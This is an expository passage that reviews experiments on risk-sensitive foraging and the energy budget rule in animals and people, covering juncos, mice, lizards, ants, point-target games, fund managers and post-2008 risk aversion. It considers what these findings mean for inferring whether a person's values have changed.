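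The birds with a shortfall had also gone hungry for longer, and hunger alone might have made them gamble. Bateson (2002), in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*, considers a later experiment by Caraco and colleagues the clearest demonstration of the effect. They gave yellow-eyed juncos the same choice at two temperatures: three seeds, or an even chance of none or six. At 19°C, three seeds a trial were enough to maintain the birds' weight, and they preferred the sure three. At 1°C, they needed more than that, and they preferred the gamble.

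### The wider record

Later tests gave the rule less support. In 1996 Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species, including insects, fish, birds and mammals. By Bateson's account, most studies found that animals responded to variability, and animals with a surplus tended to be risk-averse while those with a shortfall tended to be risk-prone. But animals were usually risk-averse when the amount of food varied, and almost always preferred the variable option when the wait for food varied. The budget rule does not obviously explain this difference.

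In 2013 Kacelnik and El Mouden reviewed experiments that had manipulated the energy budget. Houston and Rosenström report that only 10 of 35 found the predicted switch when the amount of food varied. Failures had become more common over the years, even though journals probably favoured positive results.

In 1991 Reboreda and Kacelnik found that starlings that got less food from a hopper because they were worse at using it were more risk-prone. That fits the rule, but less skilful birds may also differ in other ways. Two later experiments changed how much starlings could eat, and Bateson reports that neither found any effect on their willingness to gamble.

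A count like Kacelnik and El Mouden's does not distinguish animals that did the opposite of what the rule predicts from animals with no clear preference. In 2000 Shafir reanalysed the studies in the 1996 review, along with some newer ones, and measured how strong the preferences were. Lim and colleagues report that Shafir found a gradient of responses, and that both risk aversion and risk-proneness occurred in patterns compatible with the rule. The count may make the rule look worse than it is, though Shafir's analysis came too early to include many of the failures. Most of the 35 experiments still did not show a clear switch.

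### Mice, rats and lizards

Individual results are hard to classify as evidence for or against the rule. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011) found a shift in the opposite direction. Their mice chose between two levers. One always delivered 0.01 ml of sugar water, and in the riskiest condition the other delivered eight times as much on one press in eight. Mice with free access to food and water used the two levers about equally. After going without food or water, they preferred the safe lever, which they pressed more often than before without pressing the risky one any less. The preference faded during the hour-long session as they drank, and was gone after about 40 minutes.

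Leblond and colleagues concluded that their results falsify the budget rule, if a deprived animal counts as one with a negative budget. That condition is doubtful because the rule is about whether an animal expects to fall short by a deadline. A hungry mouse may still expect to get enough, and a thirsty mouse may not be short of energy. The experiment is much better evidence against the looser claim that deprivation makes animals gamble.

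In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025) let four rats move between two arenas. In both, food pellets arrived more slowly the longer a rat stayed. Pellets came one at a time in the standard arena, and two at a time but half as often in the risky one. Rats switching arenas had to wait in a corridor, for 5 seconds in some sessions and 30 seconds in others. The longer wait made the environment poorer, and the rats earned an average of 61 pellets a session instead of 70. They spent less time in the risky arena than in the standard one when the wait was short, and about the same time in both when it was long.

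Garcia and Wikenheiser describe this as contrary to the budget rule, but the rats became less risk-averse when food was scarcer, which is the direction the rule predicts. They did not become risk-prone, but they had little reason to, because a poor session did not leave a rat short of food by the end of the day. The researchers gave the rats extra food every day to keep their weight within a set range, and adjusted the amount to what each rat had earned. Garcia and Wikenheiser warn that the experiment may not be a strong test.

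The rule predicted lizards' choices better. Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, trained wild-caught Indian lizards to associate one coloured dish with a constant two mealworms and another with a variable reward, an even chance of none or four. They tested 24 lizards daily and another 22 every third day after 48 hours without food. On average, the lizards tested daily chose the constant dish 9.9 times and the variable dish 7.3 times, while the starved lizards chose the constant dish 7.5 times and the variable dish 10 times.

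The well-fed lizards chose the constant dish 58 percent of the time and the starved ones 43 percent, which is the predicted reversal but much smaller than the juncos'. It is also unclear whether the starved lizards faced a shortfall, because Banerjee and Thaker did not measure energy budgets directly. Both groups ate about the same number of mealworms over the 28 trials, so the starved group had to make that food last about three times as long, but the two groups' average changes in weight did not differ significantly. The starved lizards may have needed less food than the design assumed.

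### Imprecise memories of large amounts

Some researchers think that sensitivity to risk is a side effect of how animals perceive and remember food. In scalar utility theory, the best-known account of this kind, the error in an animal's memory of an amount grows in proportion to the amount. The animal recalls a reward of size μ as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation γμ, where γ is a constant. To choose between two options, it draws one memory of each and picks the option with the larger draw.

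Suppose one dish always holds 5 seeds and another holds 1 or 9 with equal chance, and let γ be 0.4, an estimate for starlings that Houston and Rosenström cite. A memory of 5 seeds is larger than a memory of 1 seed about 98 percent of the time. It is larger than a memory of 9 seeds about 17 percent of the time, because the memory of 9 is so imprecise. The animal therefore picks the constant dish in about 57 percent of choices. It looks slightly risk-averse, although it is only trying to get as much food as possible and has no requirement or deadline. When the options differ in waiting time, where shorter is better, the same imprecision favors the variable option, which fits the common preference for variable delays.

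De Agrò and colleagues tested a related idea on black garden ants. If an ant perceives sweetness on a logarithmic scale, it should judge a variable food source by the geometric mean of its two concentrations, the square root of their product. The researchers taught each ant to associate one scent with a constant sugar solution and another with a solution that alternated between weak and strong, then let it choose between the scents. The table gives concentrations in moles per litre.

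| Constant | Variable | Ordinary mean of the variable | Geometric mean of the variable | Ants choosing the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 58 of 64 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 48 of 64 |
| 0.30 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 21 of 40 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 or 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 28 of 64 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 or 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 13 of 64 |

In the second row, most ants turned down a source that was 45 percent better on average. In the third row, where the geometric means were equal, the ants were indifferent, as the researchers had predicted. The fourth row fits the prediction less well, because the ants should have favoured the variable source but showed no significant preference. De Agrò and colleagues suggest that ants may value all concentrations above 1.5 about equally.

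The ant results fit logarithmic perception better than the form of scalar utility theory given above. For the options in the first row, that form predicts that at most about 58 percent of choices will be for the constant source, whatever the value of γ, but 91 percent of the ants chose it. However, Houston and Rosenström point out that logarithmic perception produces risk aversion only if the animal averages its perceptions of an option's outcomes, and nobody has shown that animals do this.

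Neither account explains why the juncos reversed their preference when their budget changed, because nothing in either account depends on the budget. Scalar utility theory also predicts that an animal choosing between a sure amount and an even chance of two amounts with the same average will always lean towards the sure one. Houston and Rosenström list 15 studies, covering eight species including humans, that found the opposite preference. Perception may still affect how strongly an animal prefers one option, while its needs determine which one it prefers. Shafir proposed a combination of this kind.

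### Learning from the last outcome

An animal in an experiment has to learn what reward each option gives, and the way it learns can also make it look risk-averse or risk-prone. Suppose it keeps a running estimate of an option's value and moves it halfway towards each new outcome. The variable option gives a reward of 0 or 2, the constant one always gives 1, and the animal's estimate for the variable option starts at 1. After the outcomes 0, 0, 2, 2, the estimate is about 1.56, and the animal prefers the variable option. After 2, 2, 0, 0, it is about 0.44, and the animal prefers the constant one. The preferences differ because recent rewards affect the estimate more than earlier ones. Houston and Rosenström use a similar example to show that learning need not make animals consistently risk-averse or consistently risk-prone.

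Outside the laboratory, an animal can also stop trying an option if its first few visits go badly, so it may never find out that the option was good. An observer could mistake this for a dislike of variability.

Many animals follow a pattern called "win–stay, lose–shift", in which they choose the variable option again after a good outcome and leave it after a bad one. Houston and Rosenström cite reports of this behaviour in rats, monkeys and people. It conflicts with the budget rule when an animal can choose again each round, because a loss puts a forager that was already behind further behind. As in the target game, a forager following the rule may leave the variable option after a win but never after a loss.

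An animal's choices after a loss test the prediction better than how often it gambles overall. An animal that chooses the variable option half the time might be leaving it after losses or after wins, and the overall rate would not show which. Houston and Rosenström therefore urge researchers to analyse whole sequences of choices instead of averaging them.

Win–stay, lose–shift is not decisive evidence against the rule. The rule makes strong predictions about sequences only when an animal is near its requirement, and many laboratory animals may not be. It also assumes that the animal already knows the odds. If the animal is still learning them, a bad outcome is evidence that the option is worse than it seemed, and switching may be sensible. The evidence against the rule is strongest when the animal has long experience of the options and faces a real shortfall.

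### Whether the experiments tested the right prediction

Defenders of the rule argue that many of the failed experiments were poor tests of it. Lim and colleagues note that the failures tend to involve larger species, for which one bad day is less dangerous than for a small bird in winter. This is plausible, but it does not fit the recent results well. Laboratory mice weigh little more than juncos, yet they shifted in the opposite direction from the one the rule predicts. The lizards shifted as predicted, even though they can probably go without food for much longer.

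Caraco's figures count against Lim and colleagues' other defence, that selection enforces the rule only near the requirement. At 60 seeds an hour, a junco with a shortfall, choosing between four seeds and an even chance of none or eight, would make about 68 choices by the end of the day. If it always gambled, it would get 270 seeds on average, with a standard deviation of about 33. It needed 602, ten standard deviations above the average, so gambling gave it practically no chance of getting enough. In the surplus condition, it was almost certain to get enough even if it always gambled. By Lim and colleagues' own measure, almost nothing was at stake in either condition, yet these results are among the clearest in the rule's favour.

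One explanation is that juncos follow a rule of thumb, such as gambling when food arrives too slowly, rather than calculating their chances for the day. The rule may have worked for their ancestors, when shortfalls were smaller. To predict how an animal with such a rule will behave, a researcher needs to know what situations it evolved in, and the laboratory may be unlike any of them. Houston and Rosenström accept that the predictions in the 35 experiments may sometimes have been wrong for this reason. A reviewer of Caraco's paper similarly suggested that birds in a place where food was always poor might respond differently from birds whose supply had suddenly dropped. Caraco added that birds used to poor food might do better to reduce their energy needs and stay risk-averse.

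This defence can accommodate any result. Klassen (2005), in a thesis on hummingbirds, tested the model that has separate thresholds for survival and reproduction. It predicts that an animal close to starvation will be risk-averse and one close to the reproductive threshold will be risk-prone. A researcher could use this model to explain why Leblond's hungry mice were cautious, and the original budget rule to explain why Caraco's hungry juncos gambled. But if the researcher picks the model after seeing the animals' choices, neither result tests the model used to explain it.

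More complicated models can still be tested if they predict something that the simpler ones do not. With two thresholds, an animal may do best with a moderately variable option, whereas the simple rule always favours one of the extremes. Hurly and Oseen found in 1999 that rufous hummingbirds preferred the moderate option, which Houston and Rosenström regard as the kind of evidence that would support the model. The researcher also has to determine the thresholds, the expected gain and the other causes of death without using the choices the model is meant to explain. Kacelnik and El Mouden doubted that this is often feasible when a model has many such quantities, and Houston and Rosenström agree. The general theory that animals' choices serve their survival and reproduction is therefore hard to refute in practice, although the simple budget rule is easy to test and has often failed.

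The designer of a preference-learning system can therefore use the budget rule as a baseline but should not build it in as a law. The designer can work out how people would choose if their values were fixed and compare this with how they do choose. But a mismatch is not enough to show that someone's values have changed. Nobody supposes that the starlings that ignored their energy budgets had acquired new values. A mismatch may come from how the chooser perceives amounts, from the last few outcomes, or from a requirement the designer got wrong.

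## Testing the prediction on people with targets and deadlines

A researcher who tests the budget rule on a bird has to estimate how much food it needs by dusk, and a wrong estimate can spoil the test. With people, the researcher can announce the requirement. Participants make a limited number of choices between safe and risky ways of earning points, and they get paid only if they reach a stated total. If they don't follow the rule, the researcher can't attribute that to a miscalculated energy budget.

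### Earning points instead of food

In *Risk-Sensitive Choice in Humans as a Function of an Earnings Budget*, Pietras and Hackenberg (2001) had three adults choose repeatedly between a fixed and a variable number of points. The participants could exchange their points for money only if they collected a required number within a block of choices. In some blocks, they could meet the requirement by always taking the fixed option. In others, only the variable option gave them a chance of meeting it. They generally took the fixed option when it was enough and the variable one when it wasn't, and they gambled most when the requirement was highest.

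"Generally" here means that two of the three switched as predicted, while the third had no strong preference (Deditius-Island, 2002, *Are Humans Risk-Sensitive Foragers?*).

In *Human Risky Choice Under Temporal Constraints*, Pietras, Locey and Hackenberg (2003) had four adults choose between trials of a fixed length and trials of a variable length with the same average. In each block, the adults had to finish five trials within a time limit to earn any money. They strongly preferred the fixed trials when the limit was generous and the variable trials when it was tight.

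A made-up example shows why this is sensible. Suppose a fixed trial takes 30 seconds and a variable one is equally likely to take 10 or 50. Five fixed trials take 150 seconds, so they fit into 160 seconds but not 140. Five variable trials have an even chance of fitting into either, because at least three of them must be short. With 140 seconds, a participant can improve on that chance by starting with a variable trial and then deciding whether to switch. If the first trial is short, she has 130 seconds for the other four and can finish with fixed ones. If it is long, she has only 90 seconds and should keep choosing variable ones. Her chance of success under the best plan is about 0.69.

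In both experiments, participants' choices within a block often matched such a plan. This is stronger evidence than their overall preferences, because someone who had simply come to like variable trials would have no reason to stop choosing them after a short one.

The second experiment also counts against imprecise memory as an explanation. Imprecise memory could explain why animals prefer variable waits, but not why these four people preferred fixed ones when they had time to spare.

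Experiments with three and four participants can show that people sometimes reverse their preferences in this way, but not how common it is.

### Falling behind a rival

Deditius-Island tested a much larger group, 100 male and 150 female psychology students. Each made 80 choices between a sure 3 points and an even chance of 1 or 5. The students believed they were competing over the internet with someone at another university for a cash prize, but the rival did not exist. After the first 20 choices, a bar on the screen consistently showed some students that they were winning and others that they were losing, whatever they chose. Men who thought they were winning were risk-averse. Men who thought they were losing had no clear preference, and neither did the women in either group.

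*Sex differences in risk sensitivity under positive and negative budgets* (2007) reports a sharper contrast from a similar task. Men were risk-prone on a negative budget and risk-averse on a positive one, while women were risk-averse on a negative budget. The article offers an evolutionary interpretation of this result.

The rigged contest is a poor test of the budget rule. A student who saw she was losing didn't know by how many points, so she couldn't tell whether gambling would close the gap. Even when her gambles succeeded, they never moved her ahead. Deditius-Island had added the rival because students in a pilot study didn't believe they would be paid for their points, which suggests that it can be hard to make people care about an artificial budget.

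Mishra and Lalumière (2010), in *You can't always get what you want*, found that one explanation could cover both men and women. They tested 115 young people and compared situations of low need with those of high need, in which the safer options were unlikely to provide enough. Participants shifted from risk-averse to risk-prone choices when need was high, whether the researchers described the odds or participants had to learn them by experience. The shift remained after the researchers controlled for sex and for a general tendency to take risks. The earlier difference between men and women may therefore have had more to do with losing to a rival than with needing points.

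### Long blocks and quick choices

Requiring people to reach a target does not always visibly change how much risk they take. In the first experiment in *Need, framing, and time constraints in risky decision making* (Diederich and Wyszynski, 2017), 19 students played blocks of 80 trials, choosing each time between a sure number of points and a gamble. They had one or three seconds to choose, and the gamble's average payoff usually equaled the sure amount. They needed 0, 2,500 or 3,500 points to be paid for a block, depending on the session. Compared with no requirement, the odds of choosing the gamble were 3 percent lower at 2,500 points and 23 percent higher at 3,500, but neither difference was statistically significant.

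This result does not show that the budget rule failed, because the points gave students little reason to gamble more at either level. Each block had 64 ordinary trials and 16 attention checks in which one option was plainly better. A student who took the sure option on every ordinary trial and the better option on every check would average 2,700 points, so she could expect to pass 2,500 without gambling. She had practically no chance of reaching 3,500 whatever she did, and the researchers describe that level as unattainable. However, they had told students that sure options alone would not be enough, which did give them some reason to gamble more.

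Wyszynski and Diederich (2022) ran a later, fairer version of the test in *Keep your budget together! Investigating determinants on risky decision-making about losses*. They gave 44 students a budget of 5,600 points at the start of each block of 104 trials. On each trial, students chose between a sure loss and a gamble in which they would lose either nothing or all the points at stake. Students who finished a block below the required budget, which was 0, 2,800 or 3,600 points, earned nothing for that block.

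A student who avoided gambling on the ordinary trials would end with about 3,150 points, enough to meet the 2,800 requirement but not the 3,600 one. The budget rule therefore predicts caution at 2,800 and gambling at 3,600. Students did gamble more at the higher requirement, although, like Caraco's juncos, they had little to gain from the change. Even a student who gambled on every ordinary trial had only about a 4 percent chance of meeting the 3,600 requirement.

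In 2020 Diederich and colleagues had already found that students gambled more when the requirement was higher in a similar game, where they started from zero and collected points. People seem to respond to a requirement whether they have to reach it or avoid falling below it.

Wyszynski and Diederich also expected students to gamble most at the start of a block, and less as the amount still needed to meet the requirement shrank, but they found no such trend. This result is weak evidence against the rule, because backward induction predicts that students who fall behind will gamble and those who get ahead will stop, so the average over both can stay level. The screen also did not show the trial number, so students had to count up to 104 trials or guess how many choices they had left.

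In these games the wording of an offer could matter as much as the requirement. In the 2017 experiment, the odds of choosing the gamble were 59 percent lower when the sure option read "keep 70" out of 100 points than when it read "lose 30", though both left the participant with 70. Wyszynski and Diederich report that Mishra and colleagues found such wording effects in a problem about saving lives only when they set no minimum number to be saved. In a problem about paying off an imagined debt, however, a large debt made the effect of wording stronger. A requirement evidently does not make people immune to the wording of their options.

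### Eight choices and a target

Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth (2014), in *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition*, followed people's choices much more closely. Nine men and nine women each played 24 blocks of eight choices in a brain scanner. Each choice was between a probable small prize and a less probable large one. Each block had one of four targets, and participants kept the points from a block only if they reached its target. Their pay depended on their performance. The researchers multiplied the winnings in the harder blocks so that, at the start, every block was worth about the same.

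They measured how much a participant needed to gamble by

risk pressure = (target − points already earned) / choices left.

A participant with 600 points, a target of 1,035 and three choices left faces a pressure of 145 points per choice. This measure is closely related to the budget rule. If the pressure is higher than the average number of points a choice brings in, the participant should expect to fall short.

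Cuevas Rivera, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Dependent Risk Aversion*, later used the same task and published the probabilities. One of the eight pairs is a choice between a 90% chance of 120 points and a 30% chance of 210 points. Over all eight pairs, the safer options average 102 points and the riskier ones 87, so a participant who only wanted a high average would usually choose the safer option. The last two columns of the table give her chance of passing each target if she takes either the safer option or the riskier one all eight times.

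| Target | Pressure at the start | Winnings multiplied by | Chance with safer options only | Chance with riskier options only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 595 | 74 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 930 | 116 | 2.3 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 1,035 | 129 | 3.3 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 1,105 | 138 | 4.2 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

She would have to win all eight times to pass either of the two highest targets with safer options alone. At 930 points she will usually do best with a mixture of safer and riskier options, and the right mixture depends on her luck so far and which pairs are still to come.

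Kolling's participants took the riskier option more often as the pressure rose. This held after the researchers controlled for how attractive each option was in itself. The effect was consistent across people, with an average about 1.6 times its standard deviation between participants.

Every block contained the same eight pairs in a new order, and each participant saw each pair 24 times, with different targets, totals and numbers of choices left. If she took the safer option of a pair in one block and the riskier one in another, the offer could not explain the switch. Her taste for gambling might have changed, but it would have had to rise and fall with the pressure throughout the session. A constant wish to keep her points is a much simpler explanation.

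The scans suggest that participants kept track of the pressure even when they didn't act on it. In the lateral frontal pole, at the front of the brain, activity rose with the pressure whichever option they chose. In the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, activity rose as the pressure increased when they played safe, but fell as it increased when they gambled. This doesn't settle whether anyone's values changed, since a person who temporarily came to enjoy long shots under pressure might show the same activity.

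### Where people departed from the best plan

To judge how well people played, Kolling and colleagues built a model that adds a bonus to uncertain prizes. An option that pays *M* points with probability *P* gets the value

*MP* + *s* × *M*(1 − *P*),

where *s* lies between 0 and 1. At *s* = 0, the option is worth its average. At *s* = 1, it is worth the full prize, however unlikely. For the pair described above, the safer option is worth 108 and the riskier one 63 when *s* is 0. They draw level at 112 when *s* is one third, and above that the model gambles. Before each choice, the model finds the *s* that gives the highest expected winnings for the block, counting any total below the target as zero.

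This is close to the best plan but not quite the same. The model compares whole sequences of choices for the rest of the block, whereas backward induction also accounts for how the player can change later choices after a win or a loss.

Participants were somewhat too cautious by the model's standard. They made the model's optimal choice more reliably when it was the safer option than when it was the riskier one, although most of the risks they took were also optimal under the model. Under little or no pressure, they did not prefer the riskier option even when it seemed better. They also seemed to add the size of a prize to its probability, when they should have multiplied the two.

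Some of this caution may not have been a mistake. Points above the target also earned money, so a participant who was ordinarily risk-averse about money had a reason to prefer a steadier total once she expected to reach the target. The researchers' model assumes that participants are neutral about risk above the target, so it would classify her preference as an error.

Averages also conceal how much people differ. Cuevas Rivera and colleagues gave 35 people 48 blocks each and estimated how each person adapted. They found striking individual differences, which they attributed to what participants were aiming for and how they represented the task. Participants received 10 euros whatever their score, so they had no financial reason to adopt the target as their own.

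People may also apply a cruder rule than the one the models recommend. *Dying to cooperate* describes an online hunting game in which players lost energy over time and had to eat to stay alive. Hunting a hare gave them 100 calories for certain, and hunting a stag gave a 50 percent chance of 200. The less energy players had, the more often they hunted the stag, and harsher conditions strengthened this tendency.

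In a game like this a player can starve at any moment, so if she gains energy on average, she should choose the steady option however low her reserves are. Players who chose the stag because they were running out may have been following a rule such as "gamble when you are low", which is correct near a deadline but often wrong without one. This explanation is uncertain because hunting the stag was also the cooperative choice, and some hungry players may have chosen it because they wanted to cooperate. Also, where conditions were harsh enough for energy to fall on average, gambling at low reserves could have been the better plan.

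### Poor offers without a target

Mochizuki and colleagues, whose simulated players needed a certain score to survive, also ran two online experiments on people, who had no score to reach. Participants saw one gamble at a time and either accepted it or took a sure 10 points. The gambles were more likely to pay off in some blocks than in others, but the researchers did not tell participants this. The researchers compared blocks using only the gambles that appeared in all of them.

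Participants accepted more of these gambles when the other offers were poor. Their choices also depended on their earlier experience. In the first experiment, people who went through the poor block before the rich one accepted more gambles overall than people who did the reverse. In the second experiment, participants went through either a poor or a rich block between two intermediate ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many gambles they accepted in the last block, but acceptance had fallen more since the first block in the group that went through the rich one.

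Mochizuki and colleagues conclude that people make risky choices to maximize their long-term fitness (roughly, their chances of survival and reproduction), and that this explains their behaviour better than maximizing utility does. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because in their simulations gambling more in a poor environment helped only players who needed a certain score, and their participants didn't need one. People might carry over a habit from situations where they do need something, but the experiments did not test this.

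A simpler explanation is that people compare a gamble with others they have recently seen. A 50 percent chance looks good among chances of 40 percent and bad among chances of 60 percent. Mochizuki and colleagues mention this comparison as an intuitive way to understand their prediction, and their analysis gives no reason to prefer the foraging account. If participants were behaving like foragers with a requirement, the points they had already collected should matter a great deal, because they determine how many more are needed. Accumulated points had some influence on choices, but the researchers could reproduce the pattern in simulations without that influence. They could not reproduce it without the effects of the present and past environments.

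Kolling's experiment avoids this problem because the offers were the same in every block and only the need for points varied. An observer of everyday choices rarely has that advantage. A salesperson whose prospects have all become worse may start to pursue leads she used to ignore, even without a quota or deadline. An observer could notice the difference only with a record of what she was offered as well as what she chose.

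### Weightlifters and fund managers

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't set the target, but a few occupations leave good records of who was behind and when. Weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt before they lift it, so the risk they intended to take is recorded separately from the result. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero used such records in a 2012 study of international competitions. Lifters just behind the leaders took more risk than either the leaders or those far down the ranking.

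This fits Lim and colleagues' gradual version of the budget rule, under which gambling matters most to someone who is short of the requirement but can still reach it. The match is only approximate, because a heavier weight changes a lifter's average result as well as its variability. Genakos and Pagliero also found that competitors ranked near the top, where they had the most to gain, lifted less well than expected, so being close to a prize evidently affected their performance as well as the weights they attempted.

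The evidence on fund managers is more disputed. Investors tend to put new money into the funds with the best annual results, and managers usually earn more when their funds grow. A manager who is behind in June therefore has a reason to take more risk before December. In 1996 Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks reported that funds behind at mid-year increased the variability of their returns more than funds that were ahead. In 2001 Jeffrey Busse used daily returns instead of monthly ones and found no such difference. He attributed the earlier finding to a bias in how variability is measured from monthly returns.

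Later work suggests that whether managers take more risk when they are behind depends on what they stand to lose. In 2009 Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele found that managers who were behind took more risk when pay was the main consideration and less when they had more reason to fear dismissal. A manager who may lose her job after one more bad month has a reason for caution similar to that of a bird that can starve before dusk. Wyszynski and Diederich cite a similar finding from the early 1980s that business managers took more risks when outcomes were below the level they aspired to, but became less willing to gamble, or even risk-averse, when a loss could bankrupt the firm.

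None of these studies assigned people to be ahead or behind. A fund may be behind in June because its manager had already chosen riskier shares, and she may keep choosing them for her original reason rather than because the fund is behind. The field evidence is therefore useful mainly for checking whether anything like the laboratory results occurs when the rewards are large. The evidence from weightlifting suggests that it does, while the evidence from fund management suggests that the effect is hard to measure and can reverse when falling behind carries dangers of its own.

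### Why people followed the rule better than animals

In most experiments that gave people a clear points requirement, they gambled more when safe choices would not meet it, but most of the animal experiments that Kacelnik and El Mouden reviewed found no such shift. The comparison is rough because the human experiments are fewer and some are very small, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

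Part of the reason must be that the experimenters created the requirement themselves. A participant who was one point short lost everything from that block. A laboratory starling or rat may have reserves that the researchers did not count, or may have learned that someone will feed it later. The results with people were also weakest where the requirement was least clear, as in the rigged contest, or where it made little difference to what a participant should do, as in the first experiment of Diederich and Wyszynski.

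Experimenters also often tell people about the risky options, while animals have to discover them, as Ludvig, Madan and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reward context determines risky choice in pigeons and humans*. When they gave pigeons and people equivalent tasks in which both had to learn from experience, both gambled more for large rewards than for small ones, apparently because the largest and smallest outcomes had too much influence on their choices. Some of the difference between people and animals may therefore come from whether they are told the odds or learn them from experience. This can't explain all of it, because Mishra and Lalumière's participants shifted towards gambling even when they had to learn the odds.

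Another possibility is that participants worked out what the game was about. Someone who is told that points below a target are worthless, sees the target on every screen and practises first has little need for an instinct for managing risk. She only has to understand the rules and be willing to follow them. Nobody could explain the rules to the birds, so their successes are in some ways more impressive.

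### What an imposed target can and cannot reveal

The experiments establish that people can be cautious in one block and take long shots in the next while wanting the same thing throughout. They reveal much less about what people value in everyday life. In Kolling's game, a total just below the target was worthless because the researchers made that rule, so the sharp step in participants' rewards isn't evidence of how they value money or success elsewhere. In everyday life, falling just short of a target often still has some value. Ruth's contract treats $970,000 and $990,000 in sales the same, but she and her manager may both be more impressed by $990,000. If she cares enough about a near miss, she could have a good reason to take the renewal even though it can't earn her the bonus. A system that assumed she cared only about the quota would misread this as a mistake or a change in her values.

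People may not be pursuing the target they were given, even when it is explicit. Cuevas Rivera's participants all read the same instructions, but some may have wanted to pass as many targets as possible, and others to collect points or finish without much effort. Similarly, an employee may privately aim above a workplace quota, or have given up on it weeks ago. The written target is a good first guess at the employee's aim, and an observer can check that guess against the employee's other choices.

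The experiments were also too short for any lasting effect of living with targets to develop. Kolling's participants faced 24 targets in a single session. Someone who has had to meet a quota every quarter for ten years may have started taking long shots because her circumstances made them sensible, and may now take them because those years taught her to enjoy them.

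## Checking for other causes of the same behaviour

Ruth's quota can explain why she pursues the long shot in the last week of the quarter, but so can other causes. She may have come to enjoy gambling after years of working to quotas. She may also be hungry, behind on her rent, rushed, trying to make up for an earlier loss, or keen to end the quarter with something exciting. A sales record shows none of these directly. To rule one out, an observer needs to see what she does when that cause and the quota predict different choices.

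### Fear after the 2008 crisis

Some of the best evidence that people's risk preferences can really change comes from a financial crisis. *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) compares the answers that 666 customers of an Italian bank gave to the same questions in 2007 and in June 2009. One question offered a hypothetical gamble with an even chance of winning €10,000 or nothing. Interviewers then named larger and larger sure amounts until the customer preferred the sure amount to the gamble. The amount at which the customer switched is a rough certainty equivalent. The risk premium is the gamble's average payoff of €5,000 minus the certainty equivalent, which is the average gain a person would give up to avoid the risk.

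The mean risk premium rose from €973 to €2,215, and the median from €1,000 to €3,500. The share of customers who wanted no financial risk rose from 16 to 43 percent.

Losing money may make people more cautious without changing their utility function, because it moves them to a different part of the curve. But the mean premium also rose, from €649 to €2,260, among the 295 customers who had lost nothing on their investments. Worries about future income don't explain the change well either, since retired people with state-backed pensions shifted at least as much as everyone else. Gloomier stock market forecasts don't explain it well because the question stated the odds of the gamble.

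Guiso and colleagues suspected that fear was the cause and tested this on 249 students at Northwestern University. About half of them watched five minutes of a torture scene from the horror film *Hostel* before answering the same questions in dollars. The film contained no information about their finances, yet their average risk premium was $672, or 27 percent, higher than the other students'. Among students who disliked horror films, the premium was $3,256 with the film and $2,124 without it, while among those who liked them at least moderately, it was nearly the same with and without it ($2,437 and $2,435).

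The survey is better evidence about the group than about any one customer. The gamble was imaginary, and changes in customers' risk premiums correlated only weakly (0.12) with changes in their answers to a more general question about financial risk. Some customers did act on their new caution. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, those whose general answers had become more cautious sold an average of 5.2 percent of their assets a month, compared with 2.1 percent for the rest, although this difference was only marginally significant.

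In *Risk preferences and economic shocks*, Dorlöchter and Amann took away some of the participants' wealth while keeping their expectations about risk and return fixed, and found no significant effect on risk preferences. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the results of Guiso and colleagues, who also found that losing money explained little, and a loss in a calm laboratory may not be frightening.

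How long fear lasts helps determine whether it is better treated as a circumstance, like hunger, or as a change in values. Guiso and colleagues could not tell how long it lasted in the customers they studied, because the euro crisis soon gave those customers new reasons to be afraid.

The crisis also made people more cautious, whereas people near a deadline take more risk. The study therefore shows that risk preferences can shift without a requirement or a loss, but it gives no reason to think that a deadline makes people fond of gambling.

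### How stable risk preferences are

Surveys that question the same people for years give an idea of how often risk preferences change. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) concluded in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* that people's risk preferences are moderately stable, though less so than standard economic theory assumes. They shift with age, after shocks such as economic crises and natural disasters, and temporarily with stress and emotion. Schildberg-Hörisch proposes treating a person's risk preference as a distribution with a fairly stable average instead of a single fixed number. On that view, one unusual choice is weak evidence that the average has changed.

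How stable people's risk preferences seem also depends on how researchers measure them. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. Estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, was 0.61 when people rated their own willingness to take risks and 0.25 when researchers inferred that willingness from choices between gambles or similar tasks.

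A reliability of 0.25 can easily make a stable preference look as if it has changed. Suppose a woman's score on a gambling task is two standard deviations above the average. If she repeats the task immediately and her preference is the same, her expected score is only half a standard deviation above the average, because most of what made her first score unusual was luck. An observer who took both scores at face value would conclude that she had become much more cautious.

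Different measures of risk preference also agree poorly. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 between them, and unreliable measurement explained little of the disagreement. If a salesperson seems to have become risk-prone judging by her choices but not by her questionnaire answers, the two may be measuring different things.

In *Time-stability of risk preferences*, Salamanca, Cardak and colleagues (2023) used eight large datasets to try to separate measurement error from real shocks. They found that risk preferences were very stable in developed countries, except among low-income Americans, and unstable in developing countries. Much of the instability in ordinary surveys may therefore be measurement error, at least for people who are fairly well off.

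These studies mostly report whether people keep the same rank relative to one another, which can hide a change they all share. If a crisis raised everyone's risk premium by €1,000, the most cautious person would still be the most cautious, and the correlation between surveys taken before and after the crisis would be perfect. A designer who wants to know whether a user has changed needs to look at the user's level of risk-taking as well as their rank.

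If Ruth's values have changed, she should take more risk even where no quota gives her a reason to. If she gambles only when safe deals can't earn her the bonus, a general change in her values is a poor explanation.

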